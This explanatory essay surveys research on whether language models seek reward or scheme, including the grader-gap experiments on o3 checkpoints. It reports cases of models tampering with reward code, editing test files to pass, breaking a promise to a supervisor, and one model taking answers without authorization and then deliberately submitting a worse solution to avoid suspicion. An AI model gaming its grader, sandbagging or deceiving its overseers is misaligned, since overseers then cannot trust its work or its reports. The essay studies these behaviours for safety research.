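Carlsmith treats reward-seeking as one of several possible outcomes. A model that earns reward for collecting gold coins might want the coins, or it might want gold things in general, which would show if gold cupcakes were easier to get. It might want reward itself. Or it might collect coins because it expects a high score to help it, or other AIs, gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. A model with any of these motives could do well in training.

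For Carlsmith, much depends on how the number of possible scheming goals compares with the extra reasoning that scheming requires. A great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training might easily produce one of them. But a schemer has to work out that a high score serves its goal and keep checking whether it could get away with pursuing that goal openly. A model that pursues reward for its own sake can skip this reasoning. In a rough illustration, Carlsmith estimates that this extra reasoning would use 0.1 per cent of a model's computation, while the simpler goals available to schemers would save at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters.

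Training can also overcome a large numerical advantage for scheming goals. If there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every other goal, 100 updates that each eliminated half of the remaining candidates would be enough to offset this. Carlsmith's overall gut estimate was about a 25 per cent chance that scheming would substantially explain the good performance of a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than humans and understood its situation.

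Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, compare motives by how far the behaviour they produce causes training to preserve them. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that judges its output. An agent could get the highest possible reward by wanting reward, by scheming, or by having a patchwork of motives, such as wanting to pass every test, faulty or not, and wanting a high score from the reward model. An agent that wanted only what its developers intended would get somewhat less reward wherever the reward was flawed. The patchwork resembles Turner's picture, in which reward builds up many context-dependent habits. It also means that even training an agent until it gets the highest possible reward need not make it want reward.

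Several motives can earn the top score, so other factors decide between them. Patchworks of specialized habits may have an advantage because the habits are quick to apply, and pretraining may make the intended motives especially salient. Varied training environments favor more general motives, such as reward-seeking or scheming, because updates strengthen these when an agent has no habit that suits a new environment but can work out what will score well there. But if developers use only a few reward functions, one motive for each may be enough. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that the account leaves out what happens when AI systems reflect on their own motives, which might matter most.

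Developers also consider more than reward when deciding which models to deploy. They can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, credibly offering a model high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. A reward-seeker will accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse, so such tests could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. The offer gives a reward-seeker a choice close to the one in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

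## Experiments on language models that know what reward is

The game-playing agents could hardly have wanted reward, but a language model has read about it before reinforcement learning begins. Language models also sometimes cheat on the tests that score them, which led people to ask Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. Turner answered in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) that the term "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, such as writing the expected outputs into the code, and reward optimization, such as overwriting the reward function to return the largest possible number or searching for whatever input the reward model scores highest. He considers nearly all the observed cases to be specification gaming. Commenting as TurnTrout on earlier results from OpenAI, he had already said that the model was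 optimizing for things like passing the tests, and not for reward in his sense.

Commenters questioned how sharp this distinction is. One recalled a model that was asked to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another replied that it depends on where in the causal chain the model intervenes. This commenter considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, and so classed overwriting it as specification gaming, but expected some edge cases. A third doubted that the distinction matters, since the two kinds of model would differ only if they got a chance to overwrite the reward number itself. But the distinction does affect what developers should work on, because protecting the reward function becomes much more important if a model really is pursuing the number.

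Turner's main evidence is a direct test of reward tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. Training had never rewarded it for editing that code. Turner reports that the model changed the reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, but the paper's count is 45 of 32,768, or about 1 in 730. Turner may have counted only the few trials in which the model also altered tests to hide the change.

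By either count, the model nearly always left the code unchanged, as Turner would predict. But a comparison model that had not trained on these tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 trials, so training on milder cheating seems to have made tampering more likely. The experiment tested only for tampering. A model could choose its ordinary actions for the reward they bring without editing the code, and Turner acknowledged in 2025 that there was no experimental data on this.

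### What models write about their graders

Such a motive might appear in the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. It became more common during training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where the length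 of the reasoning stayed about the same.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from the system cards (safety reports) of other models. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Opus 4.8's internal activity, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell and its behaviour changed, mostly in style and presentation.

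Written reasoning is still poor evidence of motive. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text in which AI systems talk about reward, wanting reward as a means to something else, or wanting it for its own sake. The o3 checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, which fits the loose meaning as well as any other explanation. A model can also think more about the grader without acting differently. In one test, the model could lie to a safety board about answers it had given in private. It reasoned more about oversight and reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it had started.

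### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better way to test whether a belief about the grader drives behaviour is to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in the most direct study so far of reward-seeking in language models. Their paper opens with the agent that ran right instead of collecting the coin, and treats the reward process as one more proxy that a model can learn to pursue. Just as Langosco and colleagues separated two goals by moving the coin, this experiment separates satisfying the grader from doing what the developers want by changing what the model thinks the grader rewards.

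The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model might disbelieve it or take it for a test. They instead used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented memos, articles and papers that treat a false claim as true. It works as follows:

1. The researchers describe a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotes, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes.
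2. A language model turns each party's preference into about 4,600 documents. These never describe how AI systems respond to the preference, so they contain no behaviour to imitate.
3. One copy of the model under study trains on these documents. Another copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, with nothing in the prompt about who prefers what, and the researchers count how often each copy uses double quotes.

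The documents need to describe a second party with opposite wishes because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that only wanted to please users might adopt the style the grader favours because it assumed users liked it too. It would have no reason to assume this if it had learned from the documents that users want the opposite.

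The measure is the difference between the two copies, called the grader gap:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is the rate at which a copy shows some behaviour f. In the first term, the grader G rewards f and the other party D prefers its opposite. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the other party, and a gap of zero means they have equal influence, which could be none or a great deal.

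The most striking result comes from a test of honesty. The model needs a tool to finish a coding task, but it gets access only if it promises a supervisor never to use the tool. Here f is breaking the promise. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other copy has learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks promise when grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
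|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers use log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), for most of their comparisons because percentage points can understate a change when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. On that scale the late checkpoint's gap is 1.90 − (−2.31), or about 4.2, and the early checkpoint's is about 0.7.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it had trained on any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference. The model changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, and was then honest even though the documents said that the leadership wanted the task done. The experiment therefore shows that the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, but not that a belief about the grader made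 an honest model dishonest. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

### How the gap grew

To measure the trend more broadly, Højmark and colleagues used three choices of coding style unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotes. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law as a control. They finetuned 36 models for each of four o3 checkpoints and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task.

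On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against each of the three other parties. The researchers' estimated probability that it grew rounds to 1 in every case. The gaps between the other parties, which served as controls, changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The controls did shift somewhat, however, and the researchers put the probability that users gained influence relative to EU law at 0.98. The growth in the grader's favour was clear in short Python problems and in the promise test, but in coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the grader probably lost influence relative to users.

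All the checkpoints shared the same pretraining, so the growth must have come from reinforcement learning. This matters for Turner's question of whether a model that seeks reward is only imitating what it has read about AI, but reinforcement learning might have strengthened a pattern that began as imitation.

It is less clear that the late checkpoint was choosing the grader over the other parties. When its reasoning mentioned any implanted preferences, they were nearly always the grader's, so the checkpoint may often have followed the grader without considering the other parties' preferences. It also mentioned the implanted information more often than the early checkpoint did. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, but for most tasks this left very few answers from the early checkpoint.

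Another comparison bears on Turner's distinction between specification gaming and reward optimization. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On one style choice in short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

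Models in Redwood's training could have earned the reward through a habit of editing test files, without any interest in graders. Yet the trained models also paid more attention to which coding style a grader was supposed to like, although the documents never mentioned test files. Specification gaming differs from reward-seeking, as Turner says, but training that rewards specification gaming can apparently increase reward-seeking. Evidence of specification gaming is therefore more relevant to his prediction than he allows in his 2025 post.

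### An even number for a user who wanted an odd one

The researchers' summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simpler example. A user asks for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The late o3 checkpoint reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. This is similar to the imaginary coin level with the switch because the model can satisfy the user or the supposed grader, but not both.

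*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes many variations on this puzzle. The late checkpoint followed the hint about reward more often than either the early checkpoint or the o3 model that OpenAI released. It could follow the hint even when the hint was written in a notoriously unreadable programming language. It also sometimes followed the hint after the prompt had made clear that the developers did not want this. When the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

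These prompts are so artificial that the model may just be guessing which instruction it is supposed to follow. According to the write-up, the results are hard to interpret because the model goes through almost every plausible reading, often several times. The results still show that training changed which reading it tends to settle on.

### How far to trust the measurements

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did not lean consistently further than the early one, and in several conditions it leaned less. The researchers think the late checkpoint's reasoning about being tested distorted its answers. This is plausible, because such reasoning had increased, and the late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general. But one of their reasons for trusting the documents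 over the prompts is that the documents gave the ordering they expected, which is weak support for a method meant to test that expectation. They also had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results.

Better support comes from a test in which the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method could mostly tell them apart, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four kinds of task, perhaps because the original model already did.

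All the evidence about the trend comes from a single training run, and the o3 checkpoints had not been through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. They could not yet say whether metagaming fell in the first test because the model had better reasons for behaving well or because it had stopped writing its reasons down.

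Reward-seeking may also depend on whether a model expects to be graded. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. Anthropic's Fable 5 has verbal habits that an automated judge probably once rewarded. A user can get it to agree that these habits are annoying, but it has great difficulty stopping. A model that was flexibly trying to please would adapt. nostalgebraist thinks that models do pursue reward flexibly where they expect a grader, but that users mostly notice reflexes in everyday work. One of the researchers behind the grader gap objected in the comments that models regularly cheat in ordinary coding work too. One model could have both behaviours, and the reflexes are close to what one would expect from Turner's essay.

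None of these experiments can show whether a model wants reward for its own sake. A model that values the grader's approval and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified would have the same grader gap. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argued that following the hint so openly suggests a simple desire for reward, because a scheming model would not reveal itself for so small a gain. The author, who had earlier written of this checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is", replied that a model with only capabilities training would have little reason to think that openness would work against it.

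### Turner's criteria for being wrong

The results can also be compared with the criteria in Turner's 2025 post, which predates the grader-gap experiments. The first criterion was that a model prefer reward over the task in more than 70 per cent of choices, across varied tasks. The 87 per cent in the promise test doesn't count, because the grader there rewarded finishing the task, and the model gave up honesty rather than the task. The coding-style results don't count either, since the code can work equally well in either style. The odd-number puzzle comes close to offering a choice between reward and the task, but it is one very small task. Across a wider set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues judged that the two o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy a grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, so this criterion is not met.

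The behaviour largely meets the requirement that it come from standard training. The o3 checkpoints came from a real training run at OpenAI, and the documents the researchers added described preferences but not how a model should act on them. Someone could still object that standard training includes the safety training these checkpoints lacked.

The remaining requirement is that the model try to influence the reward signal itself. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints with command-line access searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, but finding or reading a grading script does not change the score it gives. Redwood's models came closer, because they edited the tests that determined their reward. Whether that counts depends on whether a test file is part of the reward function or an input to it, the same question as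 with the overwritten timer. Even if that counts, training had rewarded those models for exactly that edit, so they could have learned it as a trick without wanting to control the signal.
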